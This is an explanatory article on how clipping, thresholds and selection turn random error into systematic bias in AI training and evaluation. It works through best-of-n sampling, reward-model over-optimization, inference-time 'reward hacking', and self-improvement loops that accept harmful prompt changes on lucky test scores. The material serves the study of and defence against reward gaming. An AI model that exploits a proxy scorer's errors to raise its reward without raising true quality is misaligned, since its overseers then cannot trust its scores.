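# How clipping, thresholds and selection turn random error into systematic bias in AI alignment

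## Why random error stops cancelling

Random error, or noise, is the part of a measurement's error that varies between repetitions and averages to zero. If a kitchen scale reads a few grams high on one weighing and a few grams low on the next, averaging many weighings removes the error. Systematic error, or bias, remains after averaging and so has a direction. If the scale always reads ten grams high, the mean of a thousand weighings will also be ten grams high. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines random and systematic error in much the same way.

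Noise cancels as long as people only add and average their measurements. It can stop cancelling when a system replaces every value beyond a limit with the limit (clipping), switches actions at a cut-off score (a threshold), or keeps only some items based on their scores (selection). AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, relies on all three operations.

Clipping, thresholds and selection occur throughout the training and deployment of a language model. The model computes a probability for each possible next word-piece, or token, and writes an answer by drawing tokens at random according to those probabilities. Developers first train it on a large body of text, after dropping documents that a scoring program rated as poor. During reinforcement learning, the model then draws several answers to a prompt, and a scorer rates each one. The scorer is either a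 reward model, trained to stand in for human judgement, or a verifier, which marks answers right or wrong. An update then makes the high-scoring answers more probable, and common methods clip that update to limit how far a single step moves the model. Finally, developers deploy the model behind classifiers, programs that score requests and answers for harmfulness and block those that score above a threshold.

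Every score in this chain contains noise, though what counts as noise depends on which part of the measurement one repeats. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates prediction noise, which comes from drawing a fresh answer to the same question, from data noise, which comes from testing on a finite sample of questions. Re-running the test on the same questions averages away the prediction noise but not the data noise. Similarly, a reward model may give a particular answer the same wrong score every time and still have errors that average to zero across thousands of answers.

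### Straight lines, bends and corners

Suppose a system doubles a noisy number and adds three. The noise doubles too, but still averages to zero. Squaring the number instead introduces a bias. If the true value is 10 and the noise is +1 or −1 with equal chance, the squares are 121 and 81. Their average is 101 instead of 100, because the upward error adds 21 and the downward error subtracts only 19.

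For any smooth function f, a true value x and noise e with variance σ² (the average of the squared noise), the general rule is

E[f(x + e)] ≈ f(x) + ½ f″(x) σ²

where E means the average over the noise and f″, the second derivative, measures how sharply the function bends. The rule comes from writing f(x + e) as f(x) + f′(x)e + ½f″(x)e² and averaging. The middle term vanishes because e averages to zero; the last one survives because squares are never negative. A straight line has f″ = 0, hence no bias. For the square, f″ is 2 and σ² is 1, which gives the extra 1 exactly.

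Denny (2019), in *Performance in a variable world*, applies the rule to animals. An animal whose body temperature alternates between 21°C and 31°C has a lower average metabolic rate than one held at 26°C, because the curve of metabolic rate against temperature bends downward in that range. Denny warns that the approximation can fail badly when the spread is wide compared with the curve, and recommends averaging the function over many random draws instead.

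A gently curved function often adds little bias. For example, the logarithm of a quantity with 5% noise is too low by about 0.00125 on average. *What Trace Powers Reveal About Log-Determinants* (2026) analyzes a numerical method that uses such logarithms and concludes that, at typical noise levels, this bias is usually negligible compared with the method's other errors.

The rule fails for clipping and thresholds because they have sharp corners or jumps. A ceiling, for example, turns a sloping line flat at a single point. The second derivative is zero on both sides of that point and undefined at it, so the rule predicts no bias on either side. But noise that carries readings past the corner does cause bias. When the true value is at the corner, halving the noise only halves the bias, whereas at a smooth bend it would cut the bias to a quarter.

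### Clipping

If the true value is 1 and the noise is +0.5 or −0.5 with equal chance, the raw readings are 1.5 and 0.5, which average to 1. A ceiling of 1.2 turns the 1.5 into 1.2 and lowers the average to 0.85. The ceiling reduces the upward error to 0.2 but leaves the downward error at 0.5, so the two no longer cancel, and a million further readings would still average about 0.85.

If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a ceiling d standard deviations above the true value lowers the average reading by σ[φ(d) − d(1 − Φ(d))]. Here φ(d) is the height of the standard normal curve at d, and Φ(d) is the chance that a standard normal draw falls below d. The ceiling causes little bias if readings seldom reach it: the bias is 0.40σ when the ceiling is at the true value, 0.083σ when it is one standard deviation higher, and less than 0.01σ when it is two standard deviations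 higher.

Adding a floor of 0.8 to the first example changes the readings to 0.8 and 1.2, which average 1 again. The bias disappears because the noise is symmetric and the limits are equally far from the true value of 1. Limits symmetric about zero would not remove the bias, since a window from −1.2 to 1.2 still gives an average of 0.85.

The same condition matters in training. A gradient is a list of numbers that gives the direction in which to adjust a model's parameters. Developers estimate it from small random batches of data, so it is noisy, and they often clip it when it is too large. *Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD* (2020) proves that under symmetric noise, the average clipped gradient points less than 90 degrees away from the true one. *Revisiting Gradient Clipping* (2023) notes that clipping leaves the expected direction unchanged when the distribution is entirely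 symmetric.

Engineers accept some clipping bias because gradient noise can be heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are common enough to make the variance infinite. *Bias-Variance Trade-off for Clipped Stochastic First-Order Methods* (He, 2025) shows that raising the clipping limit lowers the bias but raises the variance, so a moderate limit works best. Clipped gradients have a finite mean and variance even when the noise has tails so heavy that its mean does not exist, and the paper proves that training on them can still succeed in that case if the tails are nearly symmetric.

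### Thresholds

If a case has true score x and its measurement adds zero-mean normal noise with standard deviation σ, the measured score exceeds a threshold t with probability Φ((x − t)/σ). This probability is 50% for a case whose true score is at the threshold, 16% for one σ below it and 2.3% for one 2σ below. A case whose true score is σ above the threshold is measured below it 16% of the time.

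These errors cancel in the total only if as many cases lie just above the threshold as just below it. Suppose 1,000 harmless requests lie one standard deviation of the noise below a blocking threshold, and 100 harmful ones lie one standard deviation above it. Noise pushes about 159 of the harmless requests above the threshold and about 16 of the harmful ones below it. The classifier therefore blocks 243 requests, most of them harmless, where a noiseless one would block 100. For small noise with standard deviation σ, the share of cases above the threshold changes by roughly −½σ² times the slope of the density of cases at the threshold. Where the density is flat, the count is right on average, though some individual decisions are still wrong.

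Astronomers have long called this Eddington bias. Krishnan and Abazajian (2025), in *Statistics meet systematics*, studied it in very massive early galaxies, which some researchers had taken as a challenge to standard cosmology. The clumps of dark matter that host galaxies become rapidly rarer with mass, so errors in mass push more small clumps over a mass threshold than large ones under it. For one galaxy, upward scatter was about four times downward scatter and raised the predicted density of stellar mass above the threshold by 80%. Because the bias also depends on the exact shape of the mass distribution, a textbook correction that assumes an exponential fall was on average about three times as large as the one Krishnan and Abazajian derived from the actual distribution.

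*Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* (Lu and Smits, 2026) gives an exact formula for the share of cases that score above a threshold when true scores follow a normal distribution. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the threshold is 2 above their mean, 2.3% of cases exceed it without noise. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 raises the share to 3.7%, and noise with a standard deviation of 1 raises it to 7.9%. If the threshold is instead 2 below the mean, noise with a standard deviation of 1 lowers the share from 97.7% to 92.1%. Noise moves the share towards 50% in both cases, and when the threshold is at the mean, the share stays at 50% at any noise level.

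### Selection

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that if three items all have a true value of 0 and each score has standard normal noise, the highest score averages 0.85. Each score is unbiased, but an item with a positive error is more likely to rank first. The average rises to 1.03 for four items and 1.54 for ten.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that, for any set of unbiased scores, the top-scoring item's score is on average at least as high as its true value. The top-scoring item scores at least as high as the truly best item, and its true value is no higher. Its error (score minus true value) is therefore at least as large as the best item's error, which averages zero because the scores are unbiased.

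The inflation shrinks when the items' true values differ. With three true values spaced one noise standard deviation apart, it falls from 0.85 to 0.54, and the chance of picking the best item rises from 33% to 73%. With a spacing of two, the inflation falls to 0.21 and the chance rises to 92%. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's correction (2007). The original paper reported inflations of 0.22 and 0.05 because of an error in its simulation, and those numbers still appear in teaching notes.

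de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026), in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*, identify when one more noisy observation adds no inflation at all: when there is only one candidate, or when the leader is ahead by more than twice the largest possible error. The added inflation is greatest at a tie. Shared errors are harmless to the comparison as well. A grader who is generous to every answer on a given day changes no ranking, and if the generous and harsh days balance, the top score is correct on average.

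### Biased scores, biased choices, biased behaviour

A choice can be good even when its score is inflated. With three equally good items, the winner's score is 0.85 too high, but no better item was available. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, uses "curse" to mean the over-optimistic estimate of value, not the decision. Measuring the winner again may be enough to correct the biased score.

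Unequal noise also readily biases which items a system keeps. Suppose one option has a true value of 1 and no noise, and a rival has a true value of 0 and noise with standard deviation 2. The rival scores higher 31% of the time. With ten such rivals, at least one scores higher than the good option 97.5% of the time. *Visual demonstration of Optimizer's curse* simulates a stock trader who picks a selling date from unbiased forecasts that are noisier for later dates. As the trader collects more forecasts, the highest one falls in the noisy period more often, and real profit drops, eventually below what a random date would earn.

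The average true value of the items a system keeps is not a reliable measure of how well it sorts them. Lu and Smits prove that scaling up the noise never raises this average if the system keeps a fixed share of items, but with a fixed threshold it can. With independent normal noise, this happens when more than about 80% of items would pass without noise, because errors then reject many items that are barely above the threshold, and losing them raises the average of the rest. The total loss from sorting mistakes still increases.

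Skewed scores or choices bias a system's behaviour when they affect what it learns or does. An inflated score in a report does not change a model unless someone acts on it. Even in training, a shift that is equal for all answers cancels out when the method only compares answers with one another, but an uneven shift remains. Suppose one answer always receives a reward of 1.0, while a better answer, worth 1.1, receives rewards that are 0.5 too high or 0.5 too low with equal probability, and rewards are capped at 1.2. The better answer then receives either 1.2 or 0.6, an average of 0.9, so training on these rewards would favour the worse answer.

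### Three questions for each stage

The direction of the bias depends largely on where the cut lies relative to typical cases. A ceiling near typical values pulls averages down. A threshold in a thin upper tail flags too many cases, and one in a thin lower tail passes too few. If hardly any cases come near the cut, there is little bias.

A classifier can flag two groups with identical true scores at different rates if it measures one of them less precisely. In the example with the threshold 2 above the mean, it flags 3.7% of a group with noise of 0.5 and 7.9% of a group with noise of 1. Anyone who saw only the flags could conclude that the second group is more harmful.

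Clipping error accumulates when the result is fed back into the next measurement. A single clipped average of 0.85 has a fixed error of 0.15, which someone who knows the noise and the ceiling can add back. But if a system takes 0.85 as its new true value and measures again under the same ceiling, the next average is 0.775, then 0.7375, and the sequence approaches 0.7. The drift ends there because a reading of 0.7 + 0.5 no longer exceeds the ceiling. Normally distributed noise has no largest value, so the drift would slow down but never stop.

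## Choosing the best of n answers

Best-of-n is one of the simplest ways to use extra computation to get a better answer without changing the language model. The model draws n answers to the same prompt, a reward model scores each one, and the program returns the answer with the highest score. Because the scores are noisy, this selection favors answers that were scored too high, so the returned answer's score usually overstates its quality. This effect is called the winner's curse. Its size, and whether drawing more answers still helps, depend on the kind of error in the scores.

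### How much of the top score is real

Suppose each score is an answer's true quality plus noise, where the two are independent, normally distributed and average zero. The variance of the scores is the sum of the variances of quality and noise. The highest of n scores is on average K(n) score standard deviations above zero, where K(n) is the mean maximum of n independent standard normal draws. K(n) is 0.56 for two answers, 1.77 for 16, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

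To separate merit from luck, take all the answers that receive the same score s. Some are good answers with unlucky scores, and some are poor answers with lucky ones. The best straight-line prediction of quality from score has a slope equal to the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the score. Noise is unrelated to quality, so this covariance is simply the variance of quality. For normal distributions the straight line is exact:

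E[quality | score = s] = s × var(quality) / var(score)

The rule also holds for the winner. The top score therefore averages K(n) × sd(score), and only the fraction var(quality)/var(score) of it is real.

With 16 answers and a variance of 1 for both quality and noise, the standard deviation of the score is 1.41. The top score averages 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50, and the winner's true quality averages half of that, 1.25. A random answer would average 0, and the winner under a noiseless scorer would average 1.77. Adding more answers raises the winner's average true quality slowly, to 1.77 with 100 answers and 2.29 with 1,000.

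The chosen answer's score in this example is twice as high as it should be, but no other rule based only on these scores can do better than taking the top one, because expected quality rises with the score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive the same formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and point out that with this kind of error alone, true quality can never fall as the score rises.

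Smith and Winkler named this inflation the optimizer's curse, according to the statistics post *The optimizer's curse*. Their remedy, summarized in the LessWrong post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, is to combine each estimate with a prior belief about how values vary, then choose using the adjusted estimates. In the example above, this shrinkage halves every score, so the reported 2.50 becomes a correct 1.25 and the ranking stays the same.

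### When some scores are noisier than others

Unequal noise can also rank worse answers above better ones, even when every score is unbiased, as the stock trader's forecasts showed. Suppose eight of 16 answers are good, with a true value of 1, and the reward model scores them without error. The other eight are poor, with a true value of 0, and their scores have independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each poor answer scores below 1 with probability 0.841. Best-of-16 returns a good answer only when all eight poor answers do, which has probability 0.841⁸, or 25%, whereas a random pick would return a good answer half the time. The winning score averages 1.50, but the winner's true value averages 0.25.

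The program would do better with a less accurate scorer. If the scores of good answers were as noisy as those of poor ones, it would return a good answer about 88% of the time, because errors would raise some of the good answers' scores too.

The damage grows with n. If each draw is equally likely to be good or poor, the chance of returning a good answer rises from 50% with one draw to a peak of 71% with three, then falls to 52% with eight and 27% with 16.

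A reader's comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* shows how a Bayesian correction can change the choice when some estimates are noisier than others. Ten boxes of gold coins each have an estimate written on them. The first box's estimate is 50, which is exactly right. The other nine boxes hold 45 coins each. Their estimates are unbiased but can be off by up to 19, and the highest is 60. Choosing the box with the highest estimate therefore yields 45 coins instead of 50. Someone who knew how noisy each estimate was would discount the 60 and take the first box.

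### Heavy tails

Noise that is equal across candidates can also mislead selection if extreme errors are common enough. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection is Worse*, simulated an industry of 50 firms. Half of all new firms had a skill of 1 and half a skill of 0, and each firm's performance was its skill plus a lasting error. In every period, new firms replaced the worst-performing 10%. The share of skilled firms kept rising when errors were normally distributed, but when errors came from a very heavy-tailed distribution (Student's t with one degree of freedom), it rose at first and then fell back towards 50%.

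The reversal follows from how much more likely a given performance is for a skilled firm than for an unskilled one. With standard normal errors, a performance of 3 is 12 times as likely for a skilled firm, and a performance of 10 is over 13,000 times as likely. With the heavy-tailed errors, the chance that the firm is skilled peaks at 72%, at a performance of about 1.6. It falls to 55% at 10 and is barely above one half at 100, because an extreme result is almost entirely luck and one point of skill hardly affects it.

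The reversal disappeared when Denrell and colleagues redrew the errors in every period, because a firm then had to pass many separate tests. Best-of-n resembles the version in which errors persist, because the program scores each answer only once. Scoring an answer again would repeat the error if the reward model always gives the same text the same score.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a related result for reinforcement learning. Developers often limit how far training can move a model by penalizing its KL divergence, a measure of how much its answer probabilities differ from the original model's. If the reward error has light tails, loosening this penalty lets the best policy reach arbitrarily high true quality. If the error has heavy tails, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while their answers are no better than the original model's. Kwa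 and colleagues also measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error, so the heavy-tailed result is mainly a warning about future sources of reward.

### Errors that follow a feature

A reward model that overrates long answers makes a different kind of error, one that averaging repeated scores of the same answer does not remove. The error can also change how answers rank, whereas a grader who is equally generous to every answer leaves the ranking unchanged.

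Suppose quality, the bonus for length and the noise are independent and each has a variance of 1. The top score of 16 answers then averages 1.77 × √3 = 3.06, and each component contributes a third of that. The winner is on average 1.02 standard deviations above the mean in both quality and length. Averaging many ratings of each answer to remove the noise raises both figures to 1.25. Better measurement therefore improves the choice but also strengthens the preference for length. If long answers were worse, the net effect on quality could be negative.

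Correcting only for length may not be enough. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. A length correction changed the trade-off between quality and distance from the original model, but heavy optimization still lowered quality, perhaps more than it did without the correction. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

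### Over-optimization in practice

In a classic experiment, Gao and colleagues tested how far a reward model can be trusted. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of a human judge. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and used the labels to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then used best-of-n to select answers by proxy score, and scored the selected answers with the gold model.

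The gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n it followed the curve

gold score = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at d = α/2β. For best-of-n the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 for 16 answers and about 10 for 60,000, so d grows very slowly with n. Gao and colleagues chose the formula on data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully at n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance.

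The gold model always marked its higher-scoring answer as preferred, so random labelling mistakes cannot explain the fall. The errors came from what the proxies had failed to learn. Independent normal noise would not produce a peak either, so Gao and colleagues concluded that the errors had a different distribution or that another form of Goodhart's law was involved.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the useful amount of optimization depends on the amount of preference data. In their model, answers have independent normal qualities with standard deviation σ, and the scorer learns about them only from M pairwise comparisons. A share p of all possible answers is relevant to any given prompt. For a divergence budget D, the gain in true quality is at most

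σ √(2 min{D, log(1 + 2pM)})

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. For best-of-n, D is roughly log n − 1, so drawing many more answers than there are relevant comparisons cannot raise the limit. Random mistakes in the comparisons change only the constant in the gain that the theory guarantees, not the limit.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results, both for best-of-n and for a smoother way of favouring high-scoring answers. They advise letting the divergence budget grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, because a smaller budget misses possible improvements and a larger one risks over-optimization.

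### Where more answers start to hurt

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call the best setting the hacking threshold. Beyond it, the proxy score keeps rising while true quality falls. To find it, they replace each proxy score with its percentile u, from 0 to 1. The winner of n draws has percentile u with density n uⁿ⁻¹, so the average true quality is

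∫ q(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du

where q(u) is the true quality of answers at percentile u.

Suppose an answer's true quality equals its score's percentile, on a scale from 0 to 1, except that answers in the top 5% of scores are worthless. Average quality is 0.45 with one draw, peaks at 0.62 with four and drops to 0.39 with 16. If only the top 1% are worthless, the peak is 0.81, at nine or ten draws. A small fault at the top of the scale matters because, when n is large, the chosen answer nearly always comes from there.

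Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, as n grows, average true quality either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. They state it for any bounded, non-negative true reward, which is too broad. If quality is 1 between the 80th and 90th percentiles of the score and again between the 99.98th and 99.99th, and 0 elsewhere, the average is 0.27 at n = 6, 0.01 at n = 100 and 0.25 at n = 7,000, so it has two peaks. The average has a single peak if quality rises and then falls only once as the score increases, as in the simpler example.

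Their tuning method, HedgeTune, searches for the turning point numerically. In one experiment, they took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made true quality fall as the proxy score rose among the top-scoring answers. When they did this to the top 5%, a tuned soft version of best-of-n (explained below) achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. They deliberately made the proxy err in one direction, so the result does not show that unbiased noise would cause such a loss.

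In a second, more realistic experiment, Khalaf and colleagues trained small proxies on between 10,000 and 80,000 preference pairs, in some runs with 25% label noise, and applied them to 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. Some runs showed the rise and fall, and tuning recovered the peak. In others, the proxy's scores conflicted with the gold model's throughout, and the best policy was to ignore the proxy.

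Tuning n adds no computation at answer time, but it requires a sample of answers with trustworthy quality scores, for example from a stronger judge. A value of n that is right on average may also be wrong for a particular prompt.

### Softening the choice

Soft best-of-n also draws n answers, but it returns answer i with probability proportional to exp(λ × scoreᵢ) instead of always returning the top-scoring one. At λ = 0 every answer is equally likely, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. For four answers with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and λ = 5, the probabilities are 3%, 9%, 24% and 64%.

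In the example with eight good and eight poor answers, soft best-of-n with λ = 1 returns a good answer at least 62% of the time, compared with 25% for the hard choice, because an answer with one very lucky score is no longer chosen automatically. But when the noise is normal and equal across answers, the top-scoring answer is already the best choice, so softening can only lower quality. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) similarly conclude from theory and experiments that smoothing helps most when the reward model is poor.

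This approach adds a second setting to tune. Khalaf and colleagues propose an alternative with only one, Best-of-Poisson, which sets the number of answers to one plus a random draw from a Poisson distribution. With uniformly distributed scores, it comes very close to the best possible trade-off between proxy reward and KL divergence. It still needs tuning against true quality, because it selects answers using the same proxy.

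### Limiting how much one score can count

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove how badly best-of-n can do when the reward model has a root-mean-square error of ε on the base model's typical answers. They compare it with a better policy that the developer would like to match. Coverage, C, measures how rarely the base model produces that policy's answers: the rarer they are, the larger C. If R is the largest possible reward, and n is large enough compared with C, the shortfall is at most, up to a constant factor,

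R × C × log(R/ε) / n + √n × ε

The first term shrinks with n because more draws are more likely to include a good answer. The second term grows because best-of-n can make any answer up to n times as likely as it was under the base model. The average squared error among the returned answers can therefore be up to n times as large as under the base model, and the typical error up to √n times as large.

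This bound is for the worst case. At n = 16, its second term allows an error of 4ε, whereas the inflation with normal noise was only 1.25 times the noise's standard deviation. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which best-of-n loses about as much as the bound permits, by placing the errors on answers that the base model rarely gives. They also show that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is close to optimal if the base model gives every desired answer often enough.

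Their alternative is a form of pessimism, the principle of trusting a score less where it is more likely to be wrong. It gives each answer the weight

max(0, (score − λ)/β)

and sets λ so that the weights average 1. With the four scores above and β = 0.1, λ is 0.5, and the top two answers receive probabilities of 75% and 25%. With β = 0.5, λ is 0, and the probabilities are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. This weighting is the exact solution when the developer penalizes chi-squared divergence, which punishes large increases in an answer's probability more heavily than KL divergence does. No answer can become more than about R/β times as likely as before, however many answers the model draws. The error therefore has a limit that does not grow with n.

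Huang and colleagues compared the two methods with n = 8,192, using a small language model, Phi-3-Mini, and four reward models. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, best-of-n with the weakest reward model, OASST, lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the base model, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant. The comparison also favoured the pessimistic method, because they used the best β but did not tune n.

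The method needs enough samples to estimate λ and a value of β that depends on quantities nobody knows exactly. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) criticize it in *From Curiosity to Caution* for penalizing all unusual answers alike, including those that are unusual because they are better.

### Penalizing suspicious answers

Yu and colleagues instead subtract an uncertainty penalty from each answer's score. They train a small network on ordinary answers from the language model to predict the reward model's internal features. When the prediction for an answer is poor, the answer is probably unlike those the reward model can score reliably, so it gets a larger penalty. The method then returns the answer with the highest score after the penalty.

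In one problem, for example, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, Raymond does half as much as Sarah, and David does 100 pounds. A long, step-by-step answer halved David's amount instead of Sarah's, so it gave the difference between Raymond and David as 50 pounds instead of 100. The reward model ranked this answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th.

The main experiments used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the OASST reward model and up to 512 answers per problem. The penalty network learned only from GSM8K training problems. MATH-500 contains harder maths problems, and BigBench-Hard covers a range of other reasoning tasks. Each cell gives the peak accuracy, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

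| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On GSM8K the penalty removed most of the decline. Accuracy still fell 1.5 points from its peak in these figures, although Yu and colleagues describe it as rising steadily with n. On the two harder tests, the penalty did better without the reward model than with it. Part of the penalty's success may come from favoring answers in a familiar format. The wrong laundry answer had ignored the required format, and Yu and colleagues think this is probably why the penalty caught it.

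The extra computing is modest, about as much as scoring each answer a second time. The greater drawback is the risk of rejecting good answers because they are hard to score. In the example with eight good and eight poor answers, subtracting twice the noise's standard deviation from each score raises the chance of a good answer from 25% to 99%. But if the good answers had the noisy scores and the poor ones the exact scores, the same penalty would lower that chance from nearly 100% to 75%.

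### Robots with a noisy simulator

In most of these experiments, the researchers don't control the reward model's errors. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) added known errors to a verifier for robot actions. At each decision, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, proposed up to 75 short action sequences. A physics simulator predicted the outcome of each sequence and scored it for progress and safety. The simulated robot then carried out the sequence with the highest score.

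One type of error was pure noise, which shifted each object's predicted position by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres in each direction. The other two types made the simulated arm respond too strongly or too weakly. Even the position noise may bias the scores, because the scoring rule counts safety violations and clips the totals.

Across all 60 test cases and all three errors, raising n from 1 to 75 still helped a little. The share of episodes in which the robot finished the task safely rose from 43.8% to 47.0%, and the share with a safety violation fell from 10.3% to 9.1%. With a perfect verifier, the same increase in n brought these shares to 49.8% and 4.5%. The errors removed about half of the gain in safe completion and four-fifths of the reduction in violations. With position noise alone, the shares were 44.5% and 9.8%, so almost all of both improvements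 disappeared.

Performance on some tasks got much worse with more candidates. When the task was to hand over a can of soda, the completion rate under position noise fell from 50% with five candidates to 10% with 75. But Khattar and colleagues picked such cases for their strong effects, and each figure comes from only ten episodes.

A safety filter does not solve the problem. In a separate count, which used saved decisions with position noise, Khattar and colleagues selected only among actions that the simulator predicted to be safe. The number of decisions that led to an unsafe action still rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75, because a larger set of candidates contained more unsafe actions that looked safe and scored well.

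Soft best-of-n helped modestly. With the best setting for each error, it raised safe completion at n = 75 from 48.7% to 53.0% when the simulated arm was too weak, from 47.8% to 52.2% when the arm was too strong, and from 44.5% to 45.8% with position noise. Each percentage comes from 600 episodes and has a standard error of about two points. Khattar and colleagues chose the best of four settings on the same cases, so these gains are also subject to the winner's curse.

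They also tried changing the relative weights of progress and safety in the score. In one group of tasks with an over-responsive arm, this raised safe completion at n = 75 from 70% with ordinary best-of-n to 86%. Across the 57 cases not used to choose the weights, it made little difference when the arm was over-responsive and made results worse when the arm was too weak.

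## Keeping changes that score better on a small test set

Best-of-n selects once, but many systems that improve prompts, agents or model checkpoints (saved versions of a model in training) select repeatedly. In each round, a program called the proposer writes several modified versions of the current system, the incumbent. The loop scores these candidates on a fixed set of test items. The usual rule, greedy acceptance, replaces the incumbent with the best candidate if that candidate scores higher. A lucky score can therefore distort every later comparison as well as that candidate's reported result.

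Hu and Tang (2026) modelled this process in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* and tested it on language models that rewrite their own instructions. The loop chooses which changes to keep using a set of items they call the selection set, and they check the results on separate held-out items. If an instruction scores 70% on the selection set and 58% on held-out items, its inflation is 12 percentage points. If the starting instruction's score was already inflated by 5 points, the measured gain is 7 points too high.

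### The error in one round

The candidate's and the incumbent's scores differ only because of items that one gets right and the other gets wrong. If the two are equally accurate but disagree in this way on 10% of items, the measured difference has a standard deviation of √(0.1/n) on n items, which is 7.9 percentage points with 16 items and 2.0 with 256.

Hu and Tang split this error into a part shared by all candidates in a round and a part specific to each. The shared part arises because all the candidates are compared with the same incumbent on the same items. If the incumbent happens to do badly on those items, every candidate looks better by the same amount. This leaves the ranking unchanged, but it can change whether the top candidate outscores the incumbent. The individual part differs between candidates, so it affects their ranking.

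Suppose the true effects of m candidates have a standard deviation of s, and their individual errors a standard deviation of u, both normally distributed. The best-scoring candidate leads the average candidate by K(m)√(s² + u²), where K(m) is the mean maximum from the best-of-n calculation. A share u²/(s² + u²) of that lead is luck, so the measured gain is on average too high by

K(m) × u² / √(s² + u²) + average shared error

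The shared error averages zero on fresh items. With four candidates, K(m) is 1.03. If s is 7 points and half of the error variance in the 16-item example is individual, u is 5.6 points and the overstatement is 3.6 points. With 256 items, u falls to 1.4 points and the overstatement falls to 0.3 points.

### How harmful changes pass

The formula applies to the best-scoring candidate whether or not the loop accepts it. Accepting only candidates with a positive measured gain adds further bias.

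Take a single candidate that lowers accuracy by e, measured with normal noise of standard deviation e. It looks like an improvement only when the noise exceeds +e, which happens 16% of the time. In those cases the noise averages

e × φ(1) / (1 − Φ(1)) ≈ 1.53e

When the loop accepts the change, the measured gain therefore averages 0.53e, although the change actually lowers accuracy by e. If e is 5 points, accuracy falls by 5 points while the measured score rises by an average of 2.6. The measurement itself is unbiased, since the noise averages −0.29e in the other 84% of cases and zero over all cases. The bias arises because the loop discards that 84%.

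More candidates make such mistakes more likely. With four candidates that each lower accuracy by e and have independent errors, at least one scores better than the incumbent half the time. If every round used fresh test items, accuracy would then fall by e/2 per round on average, even though every accepted change showed a measured gain. Hu and Tang prove this for any round in which all candidates are equally harmful.

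### Lucky incumbents

Most loops reuse the same test items in every round, so an incumbent that won partly by luck keeps its lucky score. If that score is 10 points too high, an accurately scored candidate that is really 5 points better appears 5 points worse, and the loop rejects it. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in.

Lock-in can also keep harmful changes out, because the incumbent's inflated score acts as a hidden acceptance threshold. The effect is weaker when candidates inherit more of the incumbent's luck. For example, a rewrite of the incumbent may get many of the same items right for the same accidental reasons, which inflates its score too.

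### What the loops gained and what they reported

In their main experiments, Hu and Tang used two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. Each loop started from a one-sentence instruction such as "Classify the question." In each of 20 rounds, the model received its current instruction and four of its mistakes, then wrote four new versions of the instruction. The tasks were TREC (sorting questions into 50 types by the type of answer needed), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types) and GSM8K (solving maths problems). Each task had 600 held-out items.

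In some early runs, every candidate was also scored on the held-out items. On TREC, most first rewrites improved on the one-sentence instruction. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and task, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. The proposed rewrites were therefore usually harmful, which is the condition under which accepting them does the most damage.

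They then wrote down five hypotheses and ran a larger study with eight runs per setting. The mistakes shown to the model now came from separate items, so the size of the selection set affected only the scoring. The table gives the results for greedy acceptance, in percentage points. The gap is the final score on the selection set minus held-out accuracy.

| Setting | Real gain, 16 items | Gap, 16 items | Real gain, 256 items | Gap, 256 items |
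|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5B model | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| TREC, 7B model | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| Banking77, 1.5B model | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
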